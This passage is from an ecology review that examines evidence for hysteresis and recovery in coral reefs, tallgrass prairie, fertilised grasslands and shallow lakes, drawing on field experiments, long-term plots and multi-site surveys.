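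*Sleeping Functional Group Drives Coral-Reef Recovery* (Bellwood, Hughes and Hoey, 2006) reports this difference on the Great Barrier Reef. After cages had kept large fish out long enough for dense seaweed to grow, the researchers removed the cages and filmed which fish ate it. They expected parrotfish and surgeonfish, which most biologists credited with protecting reefs. Of the 43 plant-eating species on the reef, only two fed on the seaweed, and those ate little. A batfish, *Platax pinnatus*, which biologists had thought ate invertebrates, cleared it. Within eight weeks the plots had no more seaweed than the reef around them.

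Restoring the original conditions was enough for these plots to recover, so they show no sign of hysteresis. But they were patches on a reef that still had its fish. Their recovery depended on a species that no one had thought to protect, and an overfished reef might have lost that species without anyone noticing.

Later studies have examined the two kinds of feeding separately. *Patterns and implications of spatial covariation in herbivore functions* (2025) measured both around Moorea's lagoon reefs, because earlier work had focused more on preventing a shift than on reversing one. *Herbivore community function shapes resilience and bistability of coral reefs* (2025) uses a model that varies both the fishing pressure and the mix of grazers, browsers and generalists. In the model, the mix affects whether two stable states occur at all, so a manager who knows only the total weight of plant-eating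 fish may misjudge how hard a reef will be to restore.

### Kāneʻohe Bay: a sewage cut and a cloudy month

During the 1960s a native green seaweed, *Dictyosphaeria cavernosa*, began to smother corals in Kāneʻohe Bay, on the Hawaiian island of Oʻahu. Sewage was the suspected cause, and the authorities diverted most of it from the bay in 1977 and 1978. According to *Long-Term Record of Nutrient Concentrations in Kāne‘ohe Bay, O‘ahu, Hawai‘i* (Stimson, 2015), nutrients in the water fell within 18 months and have stayed low since, despite a growing population around the bay.

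*Sewage Diversion and the Coral Reef Community of Kaneʻohe Bay, Hawaiʻi* compares surveys from 1970–71, 1983 and 1990, and reports that the reefs had improved dramatically by 1983 but that conditions in 1990 were worse than expected. The seaweed *Dictyosphaeria* remained abundant for more than 25 years after the diversion. It almost vanished between February and June 2006, probably because 42 days of rain and heavy cloud left it too little light to maintain itself. Corals and red seaweeds at the same depths seemed unaffected. *Dictyosphaeria* had not returned two years later, and by 2018 coral cover had increased and no other seaweed had taken its place.

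The record fits more than one explanation. The bay may have had two stable states after 1978, in which case the clouds pushed it from one to the other. Or the sewage cut may have slowly weakened the seaweed until the weather killed it, which would make the delay a very long lag. Some researchers also suspected that grazing had declined. Stimson says the lower nutrients "may ultimately have contributed" to the collapse. It is hard to conclude more from one bay, because no comparable bay had the same weather while still receiving sewage.

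The case shows that planners can judge a policy too early. In 2000, reviewers of the sewage diversion would have found clean water but persistent seaweed, and could reasonably have called the policy a failure. The seaweed problem later ended because of weather that no one could have scheduled.

### Seychelles: twelve reefs recovered and nine did not

Corals get most of their food from algae living in their tissues. When the water is too warm for too long, corals bleach, meaning they lose these algae and turn white, and they may starve. In 1998 a heatwave killed more than 90% of the coral around the inner islands of Seychelles, in the Indian Ocean. Researchers had surveyed 21 reefs there in 1994, so they could compare each reef before and after the heatwave.

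Graham, Jennings and colleagues (2015), in *Predicting climate-driven regime shifts versus rebound potential in coral reefs*, found that 12 of the reefs were recovering by 2011, with an average of 23% coral and less than 1% seaweed. The other nine had 42% seaweed and less than 3% coral. The two groups had not differed in coral or seaweed cover before the heatwave, but five other features distinguished them.

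| Feature of the reef | Recovery likelier than a shift when above |
|---|---|
| Young corals | 6.2 per square metre |
| Structural complexity before the heatwave (a visual score) | 3.1 |
| Depth | 6.6 metres |
| Plant-eating fish | 177 kilograms per hectare |
| Carbon-to-nitrogen ratio in seaweed (a low ratio means more nutrients) | 38 |

Each of these values marks the point at which a badly damaged reef was equally likely to recover or shift to seaweed, unlike the flip thresholds found in the Moorea cages. Depth and complexity alone classified 98% of the reefs correctly, but the researchers derived the rule from those same reefs. A check in six other countries found that both features were related to recovery in the same direction as on the original reefs.

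Fish and nutrients, which managers can influence, were weaker and less certain predictors than depth, complexity and young corals. Reefs inside marine reserves did no better than those outside. The reserves held 279 kilograms of plant-eating fish per hectare against 163 in fished areas, but the fished areas were already close to the 177-kilogram mark. Reserves might make more difference where people fish harder.

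In 2016 a heatwave at least as severe struck the same islands. Graham, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Increased resilience and a regime shift reversal through repeat mass coral bleaching*, followed 17 of the reefs until 2022 and found that no more of them turned to seaweed, contrary to what they had expected. On the 11 reefs that had recovered before, coral cover fell from 27% in 2014 to 8% in 2017 and was back to 15% by 2022, a level the same reefs had needed ten years to reach after 1998. More adult corals had probably survived to produce larvae, some corals may have become more heat-tolerant, and there were far more plant-eating fish than before 1998.

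One of the six seaweed reefs reversed. It was under seaweed from at least 2005 to 2014, but by 2022 it had 17% coral and no seaweed. The heatwave may have killed the seaweed and opened up space, which would make it an accidental one-off intervention. The reef may also have recovered for other reasons. Coral had already begun to increase there by 2014, and its main seaweed was *Halimeda*, whereas *Sargassum* and *Turbinaria* dominated the seaweed reefs as a group. The other five reefs went through the same heatwave and still averaged 45% seaweed in 2022. Browsing fish had increased on those reefs, but local trap fisheries target them, and there were evidently too few to clear the seaweed.

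### Removing seaweed and bringing back grazers

Most of the reversals so far were accidents or small experiments. Deliberate attempts usually remove the seaweed, protect the fish that eat it, or add other grazers.

At Magnetic Island, on the inshore Great Barrier Reef, volunteers and scientists repeatedly pulled up seaweed by hand in test plots over about three years. Seaweed declined, and coral cover grew much more than in plots they had left alone. Because they kept weeding, unlike in the single clearing at Moorea, the experiment doesn't show whether the plots would stay clear without it. In Kāneʻohe Bay, where introduced red seaweeds are now a problem, crews have removed them by hand and by machine and added native grazers. This has had some success, but the seaweeds regrow quickly and anchor deep between coral branches, where they are hard to remove.

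Protecting the grazers takes less work. In 2009 the state of Hawaii banned people from taking plant-eating fish and sea urchins at Kahekili, on Maui, but still allowed other fishing. *Responses of Herbivorous Fishes and Benthos to 6 Years of Protection* reports that the total weight of parrotfish rose by 139% and that of surgeonfish by 28%. Crustose coralline algae, a hard pink crust on which corals can settle, spread from about 2% of the seabed to 15%. Fish that the rule did not protect showed no such increase, and neither parrotfish nor the crust changed in the same way at comparison sites, so the ban was very probably the cause.

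The largest fish did not recover, probably because of some poaching, and after six years it was still unclear whether coral would. Seaweed cover was low throughout the monitoring, so Kahekili is mainly evidence about preventing a seaweed takeover. Limiting the catch is a milder approach. *Evidence for managing herbivores for reef resilience* cites an estimate that Maui's 2014 rules, which include a limit of two parrotfish per person per day, reduced the catch of some species by up to 86%.

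In the Caribbean, the obvious grazer to restore is the sea urchin *Diadema*. Where the urchins have come back on their own, seaweed has declined and young corals have increased. Several programmes now raise them in tanks and release them, which could in principle make a sparse population dense enough to breed successfully, but many released urchins do not survive long. Hughes warned in 1994 that even a full recovery would leave reefs dependent on one species and exposed to another epidemic, and in 2022 a new die-off spread through the Caribbean.

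### A pressure that restorers cannot lower

Towns can treat their sewage and governments can limit fishing, but reef managers cannot cool the sea. Scientists measure heat stress on corals in degree heating weeks, where one unit is a week at 1°C above the normal summer maximum. Serious bleaching becomes likely at about four units and widespread coral death at about eight.

The Global Coral Reef Monitoring Network (GCRMN, 2026) reports that the sea surface in the western Indian Ocean has warmed by about 0.18°C per decade, and that unusually warm conditions were rare before 2009 but have occurred almost every year since. In 1998, 47% of the region's reefs experienced more than four degree heating weeks. In 2016, heat stress reached 82% of them. Since a global bleaching event began in 2023, damaging heat has reached more than four-fifths of the world's reef area.

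Seychelles had its worst year for heat on record in 2024. GCRMN's *Status and Trend of Seychelles Coral Reefs 2026* (2026) puts average coral cover in 2025 at about 14% nationally and about 20% around the inner islands, well below the level before 2016. Even around Aldabra, a remote atoll group largely protected from fishing, where coral had been recovering steadily until 2023, the heat reduced cover to about 14% in 2024.

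Even where nothing prevents recovery, it may now be too slow to finish between heatwaves. On the recovering reefs in Seychelles, coral cover rose from 8% to 15% in five years. At that rate, it would have regained its 2014 level of 27% in about 2030 or 2031, but the heat of 2024 came first. Nature Seychelles, a conservation organisation, reports that disturbances that once struck reefs about every ten years now come every five or six. A reef hit this often can decline without crossing any threshold, because each heatwave arrives before it has recovered from the last. The minimal lake model with repeated phosphorus pulses behaves the same way.

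Heat may also make seaweed harder to dislodge. A cyclone breaks up dead corals and carries them off, but bleaching leaves the skeletons standing, and their branches can shelter young seaweed from fish. Researchers at Moorea tested this on 45 patch reefs. After a year, most of the damaged reefs that still had their skeletons were turning to seaweed, while those without skeletons were not. If this result lasts, a reef will need more grazing after a heatwave than after a cyclone.

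Many projects respond to these losses by planting corals. Nature Seychelles' *Reef Rescuers in 2025* reports a total of 30,000 planted corals and a new facility for growing them on land. At four corals per square metre, 30,000 would cover three-quarters of a hectare. Planting also does not prevent marine heatwaves. In the summer of 2023, one killed nearly all the remaining staghorn and elkhorn corals (*Acropora*) in the Florida Keys, including many that restorers had planted.

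In 2025 a team led by the ecologist Clelia Mulà argued that restoration cannot be scaled up globally to save reefs. Their reasons include its cost, the habit of choosing sites that are easy to reach over sites likely to survive, and the bleaching of planted corals. The argument is convincing for the world's reefs as a whole, but weaker against a project with a smaller aim, such as keeping a threatened species alive or preserving one bay's reef for the people who fish there. The Seychelles reefs that recovered faster the second time also suggest that surviving adult corals are worth protecting. But whoever pays for planting in warming water should expect to replant after the next heatwave, much as the managers of Zwemlust, the nutrient-rich Dutch lake, had to keep removing the fish.

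## Grasslands: long-running plot experiments on fire and fertiliser

The three-year test at Moorea spanned several generations of seaweed. Prairie changes far more slowly, so a comparable test on land can outlast the careers of the people who start it. Researchers have still run a few, either by changing how often grassland burns or by fertilising it for years and then stopping.

### How shrubs escape fire

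In the tallgrass prairie of Kansas, frequent fires keep shrubs out. Last year's dead grass fuels spring fires that kill woody seedlings, and the grass grows back. When fires become rare, dead grass piles up and delays new growth. The grass thins, and shrubs gradually move in.

Once shrubs have taken hold, fire does them much less harm. A single shrub can spread into a thicket of more than 50 square metres, according to Nippert‐Churchman, Ratajczak and Schmidt (2026), in *High‐intensity fire and long‐term destocking causes top kill*. The middle of the thicket has about 75% less of the fine, dry material that feeds a grass fire, so the fire weakens there. Older shrubs also have thicker bark and carry their growing tips higher above the flames. If a fire does kill the stems, the plant uses food stored underground to grow new ones.

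The pressure here is a lack of fire. People relieve it by burning more often, just as they relieve the pressure on reefs by increasing grazing, but fires frequent enough to keep shrubs out may not be frequent enough to remove established ones.

### Nineteen years of annual burning at Konza

Konza Prairie is a research station with about 3,500 hectares of never-ploughed grassland. Its managers divide it into 57 catchments, each with its own schedule of fire and grazing. Collins, Nippert and colleagues (2021), in *Fire frequency, state change and hysteresis in tallgrass prairie*, followed six catchments that had had no cattle or bison for 50 years. Two burned every year from 1978 to 2000, and in 2001 the managers stopped the fires. Two others burned only twice in those 22 years, and from 2001 the managers burned them every spring. The remaining two kept their old schedules for comparison, one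 with annual fire and one with almost none.

Grass cover recovered in the two catchments that switched to annual fire, rising from about 50% to over 100% (possible because leaves overlap). It ended up statistically indistinguishable from cover in the catchment that had burned every year since 1978.

Shrub cover barely changed over 19 years in the survey plots, which covered 200 square metres of each catchment. The researchers also used GPS units to map every shrub on foot in two neighbouring catchments in 2000, 2010 and 2017. In the catchment that now burned annually, the two main shrubs, a dogwood and a sumac, had spread over more ground. Their stems were mostly much shorter and grew mixed in with the grass.

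The plots and the maps disagree because they measure different things. Konza's researchers placed the plots in grassy spots, so the plots started with few shrubs. The maps cover everything but record only the area of each thicket, not its height or density. Collins and colleagues acknowledge both limits. The full recovery of the grass was therefore observed where shrubs were still scarce, and it is weak evidence of what would happen inside a closed thicket.

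In the two catchments where burning stopped, grass cover held steady for eight years and then dropped sharply, to about 60% after 19 years. Shrubs increased only slightly in the first decade, but in one catchment their cover more than doubled in the last seven years. A manager who had reviewed the policy in 2008 would have seen healthy grass and few shrubs.

Collins and colleagues call these results clear evidence of hysteresis. They use the word for any case in which recovery follows a different path from the original change, which is a looser definition than a gap between two thresholds. Under the stricter definition, the better evidence comes from comparing catchments burned every year. Shrubs make up 0.1% of the plant cover where fires never stopped, but where fires had once been rare, shrubs were still widespread after 19 years of annual burning. Annual burning was also the highest frequency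 in the experiment, so any return threshold would lie beyond the range tested, as in the Moorea lagoon experiment.

The evidence from the two catchments where burning stopped is weaker. Their species mixes diverged from those of both comparison catchments and from each other, which Collins and colleagues also count as hysteresis. But shrub seeds arrive patchily and by chance, and a slow, uneven invasion would produce the same pattern after 19 years even if every catchment was heading for the same end point. Unplanned wildfires crossed both of these catchments in 2008, and one burned again in 2011, which may have delayed the shrubs.

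Conditions have also changed since the prairie last stayed open on its own. Extra carbon dioxide in the air favours shrubs over the dominant grasses, as do wetter winters in some regions. Collins and colleagues expect that managers will need more frequent or more intense fires than the historical ones, so the old fire regime may no longer be enough even to stop shrubs from spreading further.

### A much hotter fire

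A hotter fire might open up a thicket that ordinary fires only singe. Managers rarely get to test this on a large area, but an accidental wildfire at Konza in April 2021 made a comparison possible. It crossed a 54-hectare catchment on a dry, windy day, with flames about 10 metres long. Nine days later, managers burned a similar 53-hectare catchment in the usual cool, humid conditions. Neither burned again in the next three years. Nippert‐Churchman and colleagues compared the two, using aerial laser scans to map every square metre with vegetation at least 95 centimetres tall.

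| Share of the catchment under woody plants | 2020, before the fires | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-intensity wildfire | 20% | 7% | 21% | 30% |
| Ordinary prescribed fire | 24% | 19% | 26% | 32% |

The hot fire removed about two-thirds of the woody cover and the ordinary one about a fifth. Three years later, both catchments had more woody cover than before the fires. The low of 7% cover probably exaggerates the damage, since the map misses shrubs that have resprouted to knee height. Ground counts showed that the number of stems nearly doubled after the hot fire, though with only 12 plots in each catchment the increase was not statistically significant. Plant diversity rose by about a third to a half, depending on the measure, and fell back within a year.

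Hot fires can kill some woody plants. Junipers generally do not resprout, and in dry, windy conditions such fires sometimes kill more than 85% of them. Resprouting shrubs are harder to kill. In Texas, the ecologist Dirac Twidwell's team burned them with a high-intensity fire during a drought and then a low-intensity fire, which killed 35 to 55%. Nippert‐Churchman and colleagues suggest that a second, ordinary fire in 2022 or 2023 might have done more at Konza too, because the shrubs were still short and grass could have grown among them to fuel the fire.

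Depleting the shrubs' root reserves is a more promising approach. At another Konza site, researchers imitated browsing animals for three years, which halved the shrubs' stored starch. After a fire, shrub cover there fell by 90%. Nineteen years of fire alone had produced no comparable decline. Cutting the shrubs down once would probably fail, as a single fire does, because the roots and their starch would survive. Elk or goats could do the browsing, but animals that also eat grass remove the fuel that the fire needs.

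A fire on a dry, windy day is harder to predict and control, and it can kill grass buds and the mature trees that managers want to keep. Not burning also carries risk. Landowners in Nebraska's Loess Canyons lead a burning campaign against juniper across 73,000 hectares. *Spot-fire distance increases disproportionately for wildfires compared to prescribed fires* reports that as grassland there turns to woodland, the distance at which embers start new fires grows faster for wildfires than for planned ones.

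Overgrazing is the usual explanation for the spread of shrubs in the dry grasslands of the American Southwest. Collins and colleagues say such changes may last after ranchers reduce their herds, as Holling had argued. They also note that slow shifts may be easier to reverse than abrupt ones, and that few experiments have run long enough to test this.

### Cedar Creek: ten years of fertiliser and twenty without

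At Cedar Creek, a research reserve in Minnesota, native prairie grasses do well in the poor, sandy soil because they can grow on very little nitrogen. Extra nitrogen favours quackgrass, a European species that leaves a thick mat of dead leaves, or litter. The mat shades the soil, catches falling seeds and blocks seedlings.

In 1982 researchers marked out 54 plots, each 4 metres square, in a field that farmers had abandoned in 1934. They fertilised 48 of them at eight rates, from 0 to 270 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare a year, together with other nutrients, and left six unfertilised. After 1991 they stopped fertilising a randomly chosen half of the 48. Isbell, Tilman and colleagues (2013) describe the next 20 years in *Low biodiversity state persists two decades after cessation of nutrient enrichment*.

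Plots that had received 95 kilograms or more a year lost much of their diversity within the first decade and did not regain it. Plots that had received 20 to 54 kilograms recovered after the researchers stopped fertilising them. When the researchers kept adding those medium amounts for all 30 years, diversity fell as low as in the plots that failed to recover.

The total dose seems to matter more than the yearly rate. The plots that recovered had received 200 to 540 kilograms per hectare in total. The heavily fertilised plots had received 950 to 2,700 kilograms over ten years, and the plots fertilised at medium rates for 30 years had received 600 to 1,620.

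Unlike a record of a single lake, this design let the researchers choose at random which plots lost their fertiliser and compare plots that had the same weather and soil nitrate but different histories. Three years after the fertiliser stopped, nitrate had dropped, but quackgrass still dominated many plots at nitrate levels where it had not taken over other plots. Over the whole experiment, quackgrass was usually either rare or almost completely dominant, as expected in a system with two stable states.

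The plots may still recover slowly. Isbell and colleagues point out that the number of species in a plot sometimes changed by ten or more in a year, so the plants can change quickly. But each count covered a 0.3-square-metre strip of a 16-square-metre plot, so some of those swings may come from patchiness. Nitrogen may also still be cycling through the plants, litter and soil. In nearby experiments without fertiliser, native grasses displaced quackgrass whatever the starting mix, which suggests that the low-diversity state is not stable on poor soil. If so, the plots may be in a very long lag, prolonged by litter and leftover nitrogen.

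### Park Grass: a century of fertiliser and a recovery

Park Grass, a hay meadow at Rothamsted in England, has been an experiment since 1856. Two of its treatments included 96 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare a year, along with other nutrients, until 1989, when researchers stopped the nitrogen on half of each plot. By 2012 those halves had recovered much of their lost diversity, especially where the researchers had added lime to keep the soil from turning acidic.

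| | Cedar Creek, high rates | Park Grass |
|---|---|---|
| Fertiliser nitrogen per hectare | 95–270 kg a year for 10 years | 96 kg a year for over a century |
| Nitrogen from the air per hectare | About 6 kg a year (in rain) | About 45 kg in 1996, 21 kg by 2010–12 |
| Dead and cut plants | Left on the plot | Mostly removed, with two cuts a year |
| Diversity about 20 years after fertilising stopped | Still well below the unfertilised plots | Largely recovered, except on very acid soil |

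The total dose cannot explain this difference. Park Grass received more than 9,000 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare, over three times the highest total in the Cedar Creek plots that failed to recover. In the 1990s and 2000s, air pollution alone was still adding about as much nitrogen each year as Cedar Creek's medium-dose plots received in fertiliser.

Hay cutting is the most obvious difference. It removes nitrogen in the crop and prevents litter from building up. It may also help supply seed, because the first cut dries on the plot and the neighbouring plots hold many species. Because cutting affects all three suspected causes at once, Park Grass cannot show which of them matters.

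Cleaner air also complicates the comparison. Diversity rose across the whole experiment as nitrogen pollution fell, and after the first few years the plots that still received fertiliser changed in much the same direction as those that did not. Most of the effect of stopping the fertiliser therefore probably came early. The exception was an unlimed plot that ammonium sulphate had made very acid, where recovery has been extremely slow. The acidity remained after the fertiliser stopped, much as phosphorus remains in a lake bed.

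### Testing litter, nitrogen and seed separately

Researchers at Cedar Creek ran an experiment to try to separate the causes. In previously fertilised grassland, they removed litter, added seed, or added carbon to lower the nitrogen available to plants, testing each treatment alone and in every combination. Over two years, adding seed had the largest effect. Removing litter raised the number of species slightly and made the added seed more effective. Carbon lowered the nitrogen but did not bring back species.

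Thirteen years later, Portales-Reyes, Ebel and colleagues found that a single sowing of seed was still raising diversity and that no other treatment was, including those meant to improve growing conditions (*One-time seed addition promotes long-term recovery of plant diversity and productivity*). The sowing had also reduced the two invasive grasses that dominate the field after heavy fertilising.

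This is surprising because Isbell and colleagues had looked for a shortage of seed and found little sign of one. Diverse prairie surrounds their experiment, but plots on its outer edge had no more species than plots in the middle. Perhaps few seeds from the surrounding prairie travel far enough or get through the litter, and sowing delivers many more at once. Seed already in the soil may not help much either. *Long-term nitrogen deposition depletes grassland seed banks* (2015) reports no recovery of the seed bank four years after nitrogen additions ended.

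The lasting effect of one sowing could mean that a single intervention pushed the grassland into another stable state. A simpler explanation fits equally well: the old species could have lived there all along but had no way to get there. Telling the two apart would require waiting to see whether the unsown plots ever recover.

A model can show whether litter alone could hold the grassland in its poor state. The model in *Nitrogen-Induced Hysteresis in Grassland Biodiversity* (Meyer, Broda and colleagues, 2023) tracks native plants, exotic plants, the litter of each, and soil nitrogen. Before litter has any effect, native plants grow at a rate of 200N/(0.2 + N) and exotic plants at 250N/(1.5 + N), where N is soil nitrogen in the model's units. The two rates are equal when N is 5. Below that, the natives grow faster, and at N = 0.5 their rate is 143, compared with 63 for the exotics.

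Litter then reduces both rates, and exotic litter hinders the natives most. If the two groups die off at similar rates, an established stand of exotics can keep the natives out at N = 0.5 only if its litter cancels the natives' more than twofold advantage. The natives always win when nitrogen is low, and the exotics always win when it is high. In between, the outcome depends on which group was already there.

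In this model, once the system settles, soil nitrogen equals the supply from outside divided by the rate at which water washes it away, however much has been recycled through the litter. Leftover fertiliser can therefore delay recovery, but only the litter's effect on growth can block it permanently. Meyer and colleagues conclude that managers may need to burn, graze, cut hay or sow seed as well as reduce nitrogen. Although litter alone can block recovery in the model, the sowing experiment suggests that it may not be the main cause in this field.

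Most other sites resemble Cedar Creek more than Park Grass. Isbell and colleagues cite a mountain grassland in the Czech Republic where the mix of species stayed the same for more than 60 years after at least two centuries of fertilising ended. In alpine vegetation, researchers added up to 60 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare a year for 12 years and then stopped. *Limited ecosystem recovery from simulated chronic nitrogen deposition* reports that the plants and soil returned slowly towards their earlier condition.

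### What a small plot leaves out

No point in a Cedar Creek plot is more than 2 metres from its edge, so seeds can blow in from all sides. A whole farm of quackgrass, far from any prairie, would probably recover even more slowly. Invaders can enter just as easily, and quackgrass eventually spread into some of the unfertilised plots. Small plots are also a poor guide to fire, because a hot fire needs distance and fuel to build up.

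Konza's catchments are large enough for real fires and whole thickets, but there are few of them. Collins and colleagues do not treat their pairs as true replicates, and Nippert‐Churchman and colleagues had only one catchment for each kind of fire. Researchers can have many small plots or a few large areas, but so far no grassland experiment has treated dozens of pasture-sized areas for decades.

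### Fields that nobody fertilised

Grassland can take a very long time to recover, even after the disturbance ends. Researchers at Cedar Creek followed 21 grasslands for 37 years, most of them fields that farmers had ploughed and then abandoned. According to the University of Minnesota's *A century later, plant biodiversity struggles in wake of agricultural abandonment*, a field left alone for more than nine decades has about three-quarters of the plant diversity of never-ploughed land and half its productivity. If the rest returns no faster, full recovery will take well over a century. Managers have burned the never-ploughed land, so part of the gap may come from a lack of fire on the abandoned fields.

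Ploughing ended long ago in these fields, so a slow recovery is not evidence of hysteresis. Short studies can also miss it. *Ecosystem recovery from disturbance depends on nutrient supply rate* tracked a Cedar Creek grassland for two decades after intensive disturbance similar to farming. In unfertilised plots, productivity returned quickly, but diversity began to rise only after 15 years, so a ten-year study would have found no sign of its recovery.

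Sowing native seed speeds recovery. In one Minnesota old field, plots sown with prairie species still had more native grasses and wildflowers than unsown plots 24 years later, and sowing worked better where researchers had first cleared the existing plants with herbicide, fire and tilling. On former farmland in the pine savannas of the American South, Orrock (2023) tested 24 native species over eight years at several sites. Added seed, thinner litter, fewer trees and cool, wet weather all helped plants establish. Most species that established were still there when the study ended.

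## Surveys of many sites: how common hysteresis and full recovery are

A single lake or prairie can show that hysteresis is possible, but not how often it occurs. Estimating that takes many sites, including those where nothing unusual happened. Ecologists looked for two stable states across 902 shallow lakes and found no sign of them.

Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023) assembled 2,986 summer averages of phosphorus, nitrogen and chlorophyll from lakes in Denmark and the United States with an average depth of less than 3 metres. If shallow lakes have two stable states, lakes with similar nutrient levels should fall into two groups, one with little algae and one with a lot. If shallow lakes don't have two stable states, algae should increase steadily with nutrients.

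### How the 902-lake test worked

Measurements from one summer can't show whether lakes have two stable states. A winter with long ice cover can favour large *Daphnia*, which graze down the algae in spring, while a good year for young fish can have the opposite effect. Lakes with the same nutrients therefore differ widely in any given year, whether or not they have two states. Davidson and colleagues reasoned that averaging several years would cancel out random variation, but a lake in a stable murky state would stay murky, so any real gap between clear and murky lakes would be easier to see.

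They first tried the method on simulated lakes. In one simulation, every lake had 40 micrograms of chlorophyll per litre for each milligram of nitrogen. In the other, about a third of the lakes were clear and followed that rule, a third were murky and had 50 micrograms plus 120 for each milligram, and the rest switched rules partway through their records. At 2 milligrams of nitrogen, the clear lakes averaged 80 micrograms and the murky ones 290. The year-to-year scatter was about 60% of the average, as in real lakes. Averaging five independent years reduces it to under 30%, small enough for a gap of this size to be visible.

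They then applied three tests to the simulated and the real lakes.

| What the test examines | If lakes have two states | If lakes have one state | Real lakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the variation in algae that nutrients explain | No rise as more years go into the average | Steady rise | Rose to over 80% with five-year averages |
| How far each lake lies above or below the fitted line | Two clusters, clearer with more years | One cluster | One cluster |
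| Number of lakes at each level of algae, ignoring nutrients | Two peaks, clearer with more years | One peak | One peak |

If lakes had two alternative states, a single line relating algae to nutrients would fit them poorly, and nutrients would explain about the same share of the variation however many years went into each average. Murky lakes would mostly lie above the line and clear lakes below it, forming two clusters. Counting lakes by their algae should also reveal a gap between the two groups, without needing a line. The team repeated each analysis up to 1,000 times, picking lakes at random and then one average from each, so that lakes with long records would not dominate.

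The real lakes matched the one-state simulation on all three tests. A few were far from the line, which the team attributes to the balance of nutrients. For instance, a lake with plenty of phosphorus but little nitrogen grows less algae than expected from its phosphorus level.

Davidson and colleagues accept that plants clear the water and that removing fish can bring plants back for a while, but they dispute that the clear state then sustains itself. In *Major limnology paradigm questioned by new study* (2023), a press release about the work, co-author Daniel Graeber says that biomanipulation cannot stabilise a shallow lake in the long term and that only continued cuts to nutrient inputs can. The many Danish and Dutch lakes that turned murky again within ten years of a fish removal fit his first claim.

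### What the test could have missed

The theory predicts two states only at intermediate nutrient levels, where the evidence is thinnest. Of the 902 lakes, 99 had records long enough for a five-year average, and only 27 of those were in the middle of the nutrient range, which the team set at 0.05 to 0.4 milligrams of phosphorus per litre and 0.5 to 2 milligrams of nitrogen. The team still saw no second group among the 27, but they acknowledge that the uncertainties were larger. A sample that small could easily miss a few stuck lakes.

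The choice of nutrient measure may matter more. Davidson and colleagues compared algae with the concentration of phosphorus in the water. A lake's own state can change that concentration while the phosphorus load stays the same, as happened when managers removed fish from Lake Væng. On a graph of algae against phosphorus concentration, part of the difference between when Væng was clear and when it was murky would look like an ordinary effect of nutrients.

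The short equation for lake phosphorus is an extreme example, in which the same load can leave a lake with little phosphorus or a lot. If algae increase in proportion to phosphorus, both states lie on one straight line. In a survey of many such lakes, nutrients would explain almost all the variation in algae, even though each lake had two thresholds. Counting lakes by their algae might still show two peaks, but lakes with different loads and loss rates would tend to fill the gap between them. The actual survey is much stronger evidence against the plant-based version of the theory than against this one, because in the plant-based version lakes with the same phosphorus in their water should differ in their algae.

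Algae are also only one cause of murky water. In Lake Veluwe they declined promptly after the 1979 cut in phosphorus, but mud kept the water murky and the stoneworts did not return for about another decade. In a survey of algae alone, Veluwe would have appeared to respond smoothly.

*Integrating water depth to predict the threshold of collapse and recovery* covers plants instead. It puts their collapse at a Secchi depth of 6% of the water depth, and their recovery at 53%. In water 2 metres deep, a Secchi disc would disappear from view at 12 centimetres at the collapse threshold and at just over a metre at the recovery threshold. The gap is large, but plants themselves help to clear the water, so a manager can't use it to work out how far the nutrient load would have to fall.

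Some of the dispute is about how long a state must last to count as stable. Averaging over five years blurs any state that lasts only two or three, and simulated lakes with occasional, unstable second states looked much like lakes with only one state. In southern Sweden, Lake Tåkern and Lake Krankesjön have shifted repeatedly over the past century between clear water full of plants and murky water with few. According to the 2023 paper, such swings even out around a level that nutrients set. People who live beside the lake might still reasonably want to prevent several murky years.

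Davidson and Sayer also report sediment records from three shallow lakes, which show that life in the lakes changed gradually for decades before the plants disappeared. This is evidence against a flip with no earlier change, but weaker evidence against a threshold, because a lake can also change for decades before reaching one.

Several members of the team have since extended the analysis to 159 lakes averaging less than 6 metres deep, in *Consistent stoichiometric long-term relationships between nutrients and chlorophyll-a across shallow lakes* (Graeber, McCarthy and colleagues, 2024). Nitrogen and phosphorus together typically explained 87% of the variation in five-year averages of algae, but only 12% of the variation from year to year. In 60% of the five-year averages, the ratio of the two nutrients was in a range where both mattered, which supports cutting both.

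They also concede that the two measurements in this kind of analysis overlap, because the total phosphorus in a water sample includes the phosphorus inside the algae. They expect the overlap to matter only in the growing season and only for a nutrient in short supply, but their averages come from the growing season. They say further work must establish whether the relationship is causal.

### Wider searches for thresholds

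*Regime shifts, thresholds and multiple stable states in freshwater ecosystems* (Capon, Lynch and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 135 papers with terms for sudden change in their titles or keywords, a sample that should have favoured the theory. It found little convincing evidence for it outside temperate shallow lakes, and few reports of any freshwater ecosystem recovering after people eased the pressure on it.

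Their strict standard of proof partly explains this. They wanted long records of both the ecosystem and the pressure on it, and did not accept models, small or short experiments, comparisons between sites, or sediment cores. Those rules would exclude much of the 902-lake comparison and probably the cage experiments at Moorea. One of the earlier reviews that Capon and colleagues list examined more than 300 records of marine life and concluded that apparent regime shifts were artefacts of longer trends. Another, on estuaries and shallow coasts, found eight convincing cases of stark change.

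Hillebrand, Donohue and colleagues (2020) made a much larger search in *Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge from empirical data*. They used 36 meta-analyses, each pooling the results of many studies of the same question, with a total of 4,601 measured effects of pressures such as fertiliser, warming and fishing. In 23 of the meta-analyses, the responses changed as the pressure increased. In eight, the spread of the responses changed too, as it might if some ecosystems had crossed a threshold and others had not.

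Only three of those eight fitted the pattern a threshold should produce. They concerned the effects of land-use change on mammals, warming on corals and fertiliser on microbial respiration. The responses did not split into two groups in any of the 36 sets.

Hillebrand and colleagues also ran their tests on simulated data with thresholds built in. A moderate amount of noise completely hid the split into two groups, so finding no thresholds in 36 sets is weak evidence that none exist. They still doubt that thresholds are useful for policy if nobody can locate them in the best data available.

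In their published reply, *Empirical pressure-response relations can benefit assessment of safe operating spaces*, Lade, Wang-Erlandsson and colleagues (2021) point out that pooling data from many sites can hide thresholds. If ten lakes flip at ten different loads, their average condition worsens in small steps as the load rises, although every lake changes abruptly. Krueger and colleagues describe the same effect in materials, where a bundle of identical fibres can collapse all at once but one whose fibres vary widely in strength may give way gradually. A smooth trend in pooled data is therefore not enough for a manager to predict how one lake will respond.

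*Special feature*, an overview of papers on long ecological records, is also a response to Hillebrand's team. It cites many past reorganisations of ecosystems recorded in sediments. But an ecosystem can reorganise without hysteresis, so these records mainly show that large changes happen and that short studies may miss them.

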